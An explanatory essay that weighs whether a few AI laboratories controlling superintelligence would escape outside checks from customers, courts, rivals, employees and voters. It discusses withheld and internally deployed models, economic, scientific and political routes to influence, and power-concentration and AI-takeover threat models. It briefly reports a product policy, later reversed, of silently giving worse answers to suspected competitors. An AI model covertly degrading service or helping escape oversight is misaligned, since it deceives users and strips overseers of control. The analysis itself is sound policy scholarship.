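# Does concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions remove the external checks on them?

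## What is the argument, and what counts as an external check?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders disagree in public about who should hold it. Sam Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, writes in the company's *Our principles* that either power will rest with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", or people will hold it "in a decentralized way". He thinks the decentralised future is much better, and adds that AI companies alone should not make the key decisions about the technology.

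That preference rests on a common argument about restraint. Societies limit powerful institutions largely from outside, through customers who leave, courts that award damages and newspapers that print what they find. The argument is that if a few companies control superintelligence, they will inevitably shape the economy, science and politics, and nobody outside will be able to restrain them. On this view, a company that keeps its best model from the public is even harder to restrain, even if it does so for safety reasons.

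Altman sells AI to the public, so wide access suits his business, but people outside the largest AI companies share the worry. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", so a handful of private companies should not decide who may work on the most advanced systems.

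A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its capability lead is how far its best model is ahead of another developer's, in time or measured ability. Withholding means keeping a finished model from general release, whether or not selected users get access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

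Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives examples such as writing the company's software, automating parts of AI research, and analysing its users' behaviour. Staff often work with fewer safeguards than customers do, and some use "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request.

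The argument applies when a company uses a model that outsiders cannot. It doesn't have much force if the company leaves a withheld model idle, since it then gains little, or if it sells everyone the same model it uses itself. The size of the problem depends on the internal-public gap, which is the difference in ability between the best model the company uses itself and the best one the public can use.

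### Three conditions for a check

An external check is anyone outside an institution who can see what it does and impose a cost on it or stop it. Between the seeing and the stopping there has to be some judgement, which gives three conditions:

- Outsiders can see the conduct.
- They can judge it.
- They can impose a cost on the institution or stop it.

The conditions come, in a looser form, from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, separates being held to account from merely giving out information. Transparency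 by itself is not enough, since a company can publish a great deal without anyone in particular having the job of scrutinising it.

Bovens's definition is too narrow for this question. A competitor who takes away a company's customers restrains it without ever asking it to explain itself, which Bovens would call control without accountability. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, use a broader definition that includes markets, peer organisations and public reputation as well as supervisors and courts. Here, "external check" covers all of these.

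Konwinski describes an episode from mid-2026 that meets all three conditions. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems with it. Researchers learned of the policy, many condemned it, and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski's gloomy conclusion is that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. That may be right, but the check worked on a product that outsiders were using and had reason to care about. A similar choice about a purely internal model would have had no outside users to object to it.

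### Who does the checking

A company that makes packaged food faces the main kinds of external check in everyday form:

- Customers and rivals: shoppers who fall ill buy another brand, and the other brand is glad to have them.
- Courts and governments: an inspector closes the factory, or a judge orders the company to compensate the people it poisoned.
- Auditors and the press: an accountant refuses to sign the company's books, or a reporter publishes the inspection records.
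- Employees whose work the company needs: the people on the production line refuse to pack spoiled meat, and nothing leaves the building.
- Rival states: a neighbouring country bans the company's exports.

Some of these people can see and judge but cannot punish. Bovens notes that many audit offices can expose waste but cannot enforce a remedy, and leave that to a parliament. Investors can impose a heavy penalty but often know little about what goes on inside. Grant and Keohane list the market's penalty as a higher cost of capital or loss of access to it. The kinds of check therefore depend on one another. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes from 2025, sorts checks into formal ones (law, elections), the spread of money and force among many actors, and "soft" ones such as access to information. It suggests that eroding any of them makes the others easier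 to erode. A list of surviving checks can therefore mislead, because a court with full legal powers is not much of a check if it has lost the witnesses, auditors and reporters who used to bring it evidence.

Employees count as an external check, even though they work inside the institution, because their leverage does not come from the company's rules. They can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and the company cannot easily do without them. AI companies may not depend on their employees for long. *the main impact from automated ai production concentration*, a 2026 essay, points out that if AI takes over AI research, fewer humans will take part, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers and less scrutiny from colleagues.

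An internal check, by contrast, is a limit that an institution places on itself, such as a board, a policy or a rule trained into its models. One example is in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. As quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, while an army cannot rewrite its soldiers' consciences. Internal checks may still do a lot of good, but we cannot infer from them that external checks survive.

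### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the argument is this:

1. A few institutions hold a large capability lead.
2. The lead gives them influence over the economy, science and politics.
3. External checks work only while outsiders have information about an institution, leverage over it and ability comparable to its own.
4. Withholding a model reduces all three.
5. So the external checks on those institutions go.

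Premise 1, the large lead, is partly a forecast. The usual reason to expect such a lead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves by doing the research that produces better AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, thinks the first company to get there might pull far ahead of the others, but that the explosion might also fizzle out or never start, letting them catch up. Computing hardware could also provide an advantage, and it is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

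For premise 2, it helps to distinguish power from influence. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Many companies have influence in the looser sense that their choices affect many people. The argument depends on something closer to Weber's sense, because a company that still gives way whenever a court or a government pushes back has not escaped external checks. Power is fairly dispersed today. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

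The argument depends most on premise 3. Its first two requirements, information and leverage, restate what a check is, but Bovens's definition does not require the third, comparable ability. The reason to add it is that existing institutions developed among parties of roughly equal ability. 80,000 Hours observes that people designed current checks and balances for "much more even levels of capabilities in a world which runs on human labour". Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar point about speed. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes her as saying it is not clear that checks which evolved over centuries at human pace will carry over to AI.

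A thought experiment by Mark Zuckerberg, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, shows how the ability condition could matter. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. The court would still sit, hear the evidence and have the power to punish, but it would no longer work as a check on that person.

That is persuasive for checks that depend on winning an argument, but less so for checks that need little cleverness. A jury can convict a surgeon without being able to operate, and a power company can cut off a customer it does not understand. The most important question here is probably how many of the checks on a frontier laboratory are of each kind.

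Withholding, in premise 4, affects the three requirements differently. The loss of information is the best documented. Kwon and Casper note that a public release brings user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal deployment brings none of these, so outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that it is unclear whether internal systems get the same assessment as released ones. Customers lose leverage because they cannot stop buying a product that was never sold, though they can still stop buying the company's other products, and the company gives up revenue from the one it withholds. Outsiders lose comparable ability because they have to examine and compete with the company using weaker tools than its own.

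Even so, some external checks remain. Kwon and Casper criticize the current rules, but their survey includes a California law, SB 53, that requires developers to send quarterly summaries of internal use and to report incidents within 15 days. They find no independent way to verify what the companies submit, which leaves a regulator badly placed, but still better placed than one who receives nothing.

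This exposes a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. If withholding reduces outsiders' information, leverage and ability, then the checks weaken. The checks are removed only if outsiders fall below the level at which a check still functions, and the argument has no premise about where that level is.

### People misusing AI, or AI escaping people

Concerns about unchecked power cover two different threats. An AI might obey its owners, who use it to get their way over everyone else, or it might pursue its own goals without anyone, including its owners, being able to stop it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* warns that conflating these threats makes it nearly impossible to think about what governance would help. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction by noting that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

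The argument about external checks concerns people who misuse obedient AI, so making AI do what its developers want would not answer it and might make the problem worse. 80,000 Hours suggests that people seeking power may hold back if they fear their AI will turn on them, and reliable obedience would remove that fear.

Public statements of the argument sometimes mix a fear of the AI with a fear of the people who control it. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", whatever they say about safety. The passage is about how humanity can keep control of AI, and his stated worry there is a single superintelligence that other systems cannot check, which is largely a fear of the AI. Elsewhere in the same essay he argues that concentrating power over superintelligence in a few hands leads to worse outcomes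 for everyone else, whether those hands belong to individuals, businesses or governments. That claim is about people, and evidence for one fear is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### A strong reading and a weak one

On the strong reading of the argument, concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions inevitably removes the external checks on them. On the weak reading, it weakens those checks if a company's lead is large and lasting, the company uses the withheld model itself, no law or contract gives outsiders access, and the company needs few people to carry out its plans.

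Neither reading goes as far as what Stead and Hobbs call extreme AI-driven power concentration, in which a small group severely disempowers most people and entrenches itself so that nobody can reverse the result. A company could escape its checks without doing this, and the objection would then be that everyone else was relying on its restraint.

The strong reading claims inevitability, so one counterexample would refute it. That counterexample would have to be a check that still works against a company far more capable than its overseers, either because it does not depend on matching the company's intelligence or because the overseer has comparable AI. A present-day company that withheld a model and still had to answer to a regulator would show that withholding alone does not remove checks at today's levels of ability, but a defender could reply that the company's lead was not yet large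 enough. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but its statement that such concentration "certainly doesn't seem inevitable" counts against the strong reading.

The weak reading is harder to refute, partly because a vague version of it, that some check somewhere will weaken a little, is almost trivially true. Specifying its conditions makes it testable. It would be false if outsiders regularly lost no influence when those conditions held, for instance if customers, courts and rival states had as much influence over a company after it withheld a model as before. It would matter much less if the conditions were rare, for instance if leads vanished within weeks or laboratories could not run without thousands of willing staff.

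## How would control of superintelligence become influence over the economy, science and politics?

A company that owns a superintelligence starts with very capable software and the computers to run it. Premise 2 also requires the company to get its way when other people object. To do so, it must turn the software into something those people want or fear losing, such as money, knowledge, or services that a government can't do without. How this works and why it can fail differ across the economy, science and politics.

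### The economy

Most income today goes to people who work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI can do a job more cheaply than a person, the employer pays the owners of the AI, its chips and its data centres instead of paying wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will continue if AI can do nearly all mental work, because it could do the new tasks too.

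Workers need not get poorer for income to shift away from them. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled moderate automation in the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12% and wages rise, but labour's share of income falls. (Wages fall too if the supply of capital can't expand.)

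A falling labour share doesn't by itself make an AI company powerful, because the owners of capital also include chipmakers, landlords and pension funds. The money would concentrate in a few laboratories only if their profits equalled a large part of what their customers save on labour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's bookkeeping firms take in $100 billion a year, pay $90 billion in wages and keep $10 billion as profit. Then an AI appears that can do all the work with $20 billion of computing.

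If several developers sell access to such an AI, none can charge much above cost, because the bookkeeping firms would switch to another developer. Say access costs $25 billion. The bookkeeping firms also compete with one another, so they pass on the saving and charge their clients about $35 billion.

Now suppose only one developer has the AI, keeps it to itself, and opens its own bookkeeping business. Its only competitors are firms that still employ people. Those firms lose money if they charge less than $90 billion in total, so the developer charges slightly less than that and takes the whole market.

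| $ billion a year | Before AI | Several developers sell access | One developer keeps the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients pay | 100 | 35 | 90 |
| Wages | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Bookkeeping firms' profit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| AI developers' profit | 0 | 5 | 70 |

The bookkeepers lose their wages either way, but most of the savings go to clients if several developers sell access, and to the developer if only one has the AI.

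Only $10 billion of the $65 billion gap, though, comes from the developer keeping the model to itself and putting the bookkeeping firms out of business. The other $55 billion comes from having no rival, because a sole developer that sold access could charge $80 billion for it and make $60 billion, while the firms kept their usual profit.

Running the business itself does give the developer a benefit that isn't in the table, because replacing the bookkeeping firms leaves it with one less group of organised critics. Firms that buy access have money, lawyers and probably a trade association, and reason to complain if the developer treats them badly.

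If a company could do this in one industry after another, its income would compound. 80,000 Hours calls the extreme case "outgrowing the world", in which a company keeps its monopoly and grows faster than everyone else for long enough to end up with almost all the world's resources. A company that started with 1% of world output and grew by 50% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would pass half of the total in a little over twelve years. That is a long time to keep a monopoly, and 80,000 Hours itself calls this route speculative.

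Competition is one reason to doubt that control of superintelligence would become influence over the economy, science and politics. Once a second developer sells comparable access, bookkeeping prices fall towards $35 billion, whatever the first developer does with its model.

Slow adoption could also delay the influence that comes from controlling superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. Creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and widespread use of the tool by law firms is diffusion. According to Velikov's summary, the essay concludes that the economic transformation will take decades rather than years, because organisations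 change slowly and safety requirements limit what they can deploy. AI has become far better at hard research problems since the essay appeared in 2025, but that progress is mostly invention, so it is weak evidence against a claim about diffusion.

How much slow adoption protects anyone depends on who has to adopt the technology. A developer that runs its own law firm doesn't need to persuade senior partners to change how they work. It still needs clients, a licence to practise and judges who will accept its filings, and a company that wanted to run hospitals or airlines would need much more. Slow adoption probably protects heavily regulated industries for a long time, and bookkeeping for a much shorter time.

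### Science

Influence over science can come sooner, because a laboratory doesn't have to wait for others to adopt its model. It can choose a problem, run the model on it and decide what to publish.

In September 2026, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had heard rumours that two of the problems had been solved, and used the model on the rest. The effort involved roughly 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Altman said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could do it too. Mathematicians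 might have chosen the same question, but rivalry between two companies decided when it got this much effort.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related questions. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had picked up the research direction from them, and whether their private work in OpenAI's coding tool had played any part. OpenAI replied that it had not looked at their data, and Altman said the two approaches appeared to differ. But the company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The mathematicians' position was similar to the bookkeepers', since the company that sold them their tools could also compete with them using vastly more computing power.

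The owner also controls the timing and terms of publication. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The advisory group consists of outside mathematicians whom OpenAI does not pay and who may criticise it in public. After OpenAI had announced many results without giving details, the group asked mathematicians how laboratories should release such work, and over 600 replied. A mathematician who had spent years on a problem might reasonably have wanted to know whether the model had resolved it.

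AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It asks any that continue to publish promptly and disclose the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the cost. It also asks them to disclose how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve, because outsiders can't tell how good the model is without knowing its failures.

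One of the many papers OpenAI released on 24 November was about matrix multiplication, which means multiplying two square grids of numbers and takes up much of the computing in AI. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows, and cleverer methods had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. The November paper proved that no method can do better. For grids with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would cut the number of steps from a trillion to about a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can wipe out such a gain in practice.

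The same batch settled two questions about linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from warehouses. Earlier methods that were guaranteed to be efficient could need more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. OpenAI's model found an efficient method whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits they have.

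It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear programme form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan, moves along the shape's edges from corner to corner. The conjecture was that a fairly short path always exists, with a length that grows only polynomially with the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) writes that this was one of two problems he had posed to large online collaborations, in 2010 and 2015. OpenAI solved both on the same day, and he learned of the linear programming results from a colleague's email.

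The papers didn't meet the advisory group's terms. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI did not name the model or disclose the computing time, the instructions it gave the model or how much its researchers had steered the work. The group can see and judge some of what OpenAI does, but the only penalty it can impose is embarrassment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that the group also won't advise the company on how quickly to advance its internal research.

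Few outsiders could do the work themselves. Konwinski complains that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI but now can't get access to the best systems, so scientists who want to work at the frontier have to join a company. Coda Story reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI in July 2026, a few hours after he received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. His move fits Konwinski's complaint, but one case is weak evidence of a general drain. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* explains that the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI, fear that commercial influence could make their field lose control of its own research agenda.

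Still, once a company publishes a proof, it has little control over what others do with it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts says she hasn't looked at the proof of the Hirsch result. She believes it because it comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so she doesn't need to trust OpenAI or match its model. She then applies the result to earlier work, in which she and her colleagues showed that a version of the simplex method that slightly shifts the problem's constraints always runs in polynomial time. Since the conjecture is now known to be false, the shift provably speeds the method up.

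Two other outsiders, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that one step of the proof in the matrix paper was a major theorem in its own right, which OpenAI had not announced. The theorem gives a lower bound on the size of any circuit that checks a list for repeated items, a question on which progress had been stalled since the early 1970s. Zamir thinks it's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. If nobody had, OpenAI had little control over what other people would learn from the paper.

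Mathematics is the easiest case for this reply, because outsiders can check the proof itself. A claim that a drug works rests on trials, and someone who has only the company's report can't verify it with a proof checker such as Lean. Even in mathematics, outsiders can check only what the company releases. Scientific American cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024. Its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. The owner of the best model therefore has a lot of influence over which questions get answered and when, but much less over whether people believe the answers or what they do with them.

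### Politics

Rulers have usually had to bargain with their people because they needed things from them, such as the work, taxes and military service that Kulveit and colleagues list. A state that needed educated workers had a reason to pay for schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers turning up and following orders. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this implicit influence from explicit influence, such as voting, and suspect that the implicit kind may matter more. It is hard to notice because every society so far has had it.

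Automation could weaken the checks that exist because institutions need people's work, obedience and taxes. If AI does most of the work, a strike doesn't stop much. If AI runs the weapons and the surveillance, a government has less need for soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. And if taxes on AI profits fund the state, it loses less money when its citizens are ill or badly educated.

Bastani and colleagues note that most EU countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so governments lose revenue when income moves from wages to profits. With invented rates of 40% and 20%, for example, every €100 that moves costs the treasury €20. In their main scenario, where public services keep up with what people want, the EU's deficit rises by nearly 1% of output even though output has grown by 12%. (It falls by 1.5% if governments hold services fixed.) Countries whose AI belongs to foreigners do worse,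 because some of the profits leave the country untaxed. A government in that position may have to collect more from a few very large companies, and it will take their threats to leave seriously.

Some countries already live on money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil producers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people participate less in politics when they pay little tax, and that the government can use income from other sources to keep the army and the elite loyal.

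*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. But it says that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries illustrate the problem better because their rulers have often been generous, which shows that people can be comfortable and still have very little say in how they are governed.

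Norway doesn't fit the comparison neatly, because it found oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy. Its government still taxes ordinary incomes heavily, so its citizens kept the leverage that comes from paying taxes. Even so, Norway suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they existed before it.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, thinks all this could happen without a coup. In an 80,000 Hours interview, she describes labour as something valuable that everyone owns and nobody can take from them. Large projects, including bad ones, have needed many willing people. The profile's examples are the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. If AI can replace those workers, a small group no longer has to persuade them that its actions are acceptable.

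In the future Hadshar imagines, the United States still holds elections. Political parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best handouts. They are getting richer and don't much mind. Meanwhile a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

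A government that no longer needs its citizens becomes more powerful, but that doesn't necessarily make an AI company more powerful. The company gains power only if the government comes to depend on it, or if the company can influence the people who make the decisions.

Governments could come to depend on an AI company through procurement. Hadshar expects that a company with a big enough lead would become one of the only suppliers of AI to government. If a tax office had used one company's AI for ten years and let its human staff go, it couldn't easily cancel the contract, because nobody else would know how to collect the taxes. The company wouldn't have to make threats, because any minister considering a new regulation would already know the government relied on it. Whether the state could respond by taking over the company depends on how well its powers hold up against better AI.

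Companies can lobby without superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes, and note that AI companies already have an incentive to resist some regulation. Better AI might make lobbying more effective. 80,000 Hours describes possible campaigns tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and superhuman help with re-election, but says nobody knows how well they would work. People may be fairly hard to manipulate.

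However, people do not lose their voting or property rights just because they stop working. Retired people no longer sell their labour, few could serve in an army, and many receive more from the treasury than they pay in. Politicians still court them because they vote. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live in societies that still run on other people's work, but it shows that a group can lose its economic leverage and keep its political influence.

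Property law also limits the owner of the AI. The developer in the bookkeeping example has $70 billion a year only because courts enforce its contracts and police protect its data centres. The legislature that wrote those laws can tax the $70 billion or break up the company. It would have a reason to do so, because the people who used to earn $90 billion as bookkeepers can still vote.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections can continue but lose most of their effect. Politicians might depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. They also see a drawback to redistribution, because people who live on state payments would rely on a government that no longer needs them.

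Voters' ability to limit this influence depends heavily on how quickly AI replaces workers. If that takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters will have many years to shape tax and ownership rules while they still have economic leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally assume uninterrupted technological progress, and any interruption would give voters more time. If the change takes three or four years, they might have only one election in which to act. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, recommends protecting the free press and fair labour markets now. He also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate corporate and government power.

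### Does "inevitably" survive?

Some influence is nearly certain. OpenAI already decides which open problems to work on with a mathematical model that no university has. Any company whose AI could replace much of the world's office work would affect wages and tax revenue, whether it meant to or not. But large oil companies also have this kind of influence, and they still lose court cases and pay fines.

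The argument needs influence that nobody can effectively resist, and for that several other things would have to be true:

- No rival sells comparable AI, so customers and governments have nowhere else to go.
- The company can enter new markets faster than regulators, licensing bodies and cautious clients can slow it down.
- It can keep important discoveries to itself, or publish them in a form that outsiders can't check.
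- It needs so few people that employees, officials and soldiers can't stop it by refusing to help.
- Governments rely on it for revenue or essential services, and can neither replace it nor take it over.
- Voters and legislators fail to tax or regulate it while they still have the leverage to do so.

Owning a superintelligence would not by itself guarantee any of these, so "inevitably" is too strong. But a large lead would make several of them more likely at once. A company with no rivals would collect the $70 billion, could afford the best lobbyists, and would be the only bidder when the tax office's contract came up for renewal.

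## Do rival laboratories keep the leader in check?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each led the public rankings at some point in autumn 2026, and anyone with enough hardware could download a model nearly as good as the best one available in early September. Premise 1 is that a few institutions have a large capability lead. The public evidence suggests that at the end of 2026 a handful of companies did lead everyone else, but only by months, and none of them was far ahead of the next.

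### What a close rival can do

A second developer restrains the first mainly by giving its customers an alternative. In September 2026 the two leading models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists both at $10 per million tokens (short chunks of text) that the customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes. In November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at 20% less than its predecessor, which also comes to $8 and $40.

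The two companies may charge the same price because competition prevents either from charging more, or because each is content to match the other. Competition is the better explanation here, since both prices fell by a fifth in about two months.

Cheaper models also put pressure on the leader. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculates that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. In Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But Mozilla campaigns for such models, and better chips must explain some of the drop.

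Customers do switch to rival models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. If that still holds, another closed laboratory is a bigger threat to the leader than a cheap open-weight follower.

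A rival can also test a company's claims, and it has good reason both to look for faults and to exaggerate them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it announced that the model had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine. Outsiders could spot the difference because both companies sell their models and a public leaderboard lists the results. Nobody outside a laboratory can run that comparison on a model it keeps to itself, unless the laboratories give each other access. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #189* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping them do so.

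An AI company loses business to its rivals only when its customers object to what it does. In the bookkeeping example, competition between developers helped the clients but not the bookkeepers. People who are harmed by an AI company but buy nothing from it cannot take their business elsewhere.

### How far apart the laboratories are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on that index in November and came three points behind on a similar one from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

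A three-point gap is very small. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable 5.1 lost its lead over GPT-6 Astra around Astra's launch, when Artificial Analysis changed only the choice of tests in its index. Fable led 66 to 61 at first and 57 to 55 four days later, and three days after that the two models tied at 53.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open model's score and finds the date when a closed model on public sale first scored as high. On the day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

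A lag of this kind measures the age of the abilities anyone can download but, as yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it doesn't measure how far they are from today's best model. Between January and May 2026, open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Scores rise in spurts, so converting points into months is always rough.

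The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, which matters because laboratories have cited hacking ability as a reason to withhold models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested cyber abilities since 2023 and has always found that a closed model performed best. It estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month figure comes from short, separate tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. The simulations are closer to real hacking, but AISI ran fewer of them and trusts the result less.

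Comparisons between countries vary more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The Next Web (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the gap has "collapsed to 2.7%". That figure is a 39-point difference divided by a rating of about 1,500 on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The percentage means little because the rating has no natural zero. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. People asking everyday questions may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal in research or hacking.

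Running a model also takes much more hardware than downloading it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Open weights therefore mostly help other companies compete with the leader, and are much less useful to a person with a laptop.

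All these figures exclude unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* warns that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so its estimate probably understates the true gap. In September, OpenAI worked on the Millennium Prize problems with an internal model that was not on sale. Two companies' public models could be tied while either company has a large lead with its unreleased models.

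### Who has the chips

AI companies' suppliers are more concentrated than the AI companies themselves. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Google is both a frontier laboratory and one of the three companies that hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. Zvi notes in *AI #192* that Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt in October to pay for TPUs. Google designs those chips, so one of Anthropic's closest competitors is also one of its main suppliers. Google could use that position to restrain Anthropic, but it also earns money when Anthropic grows.

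China produces most of the best open-weight models, but Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the country has enough electricity but too few good chips. Epoch AI worked out from satellite images that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Huawei's entire output this year will amount to less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

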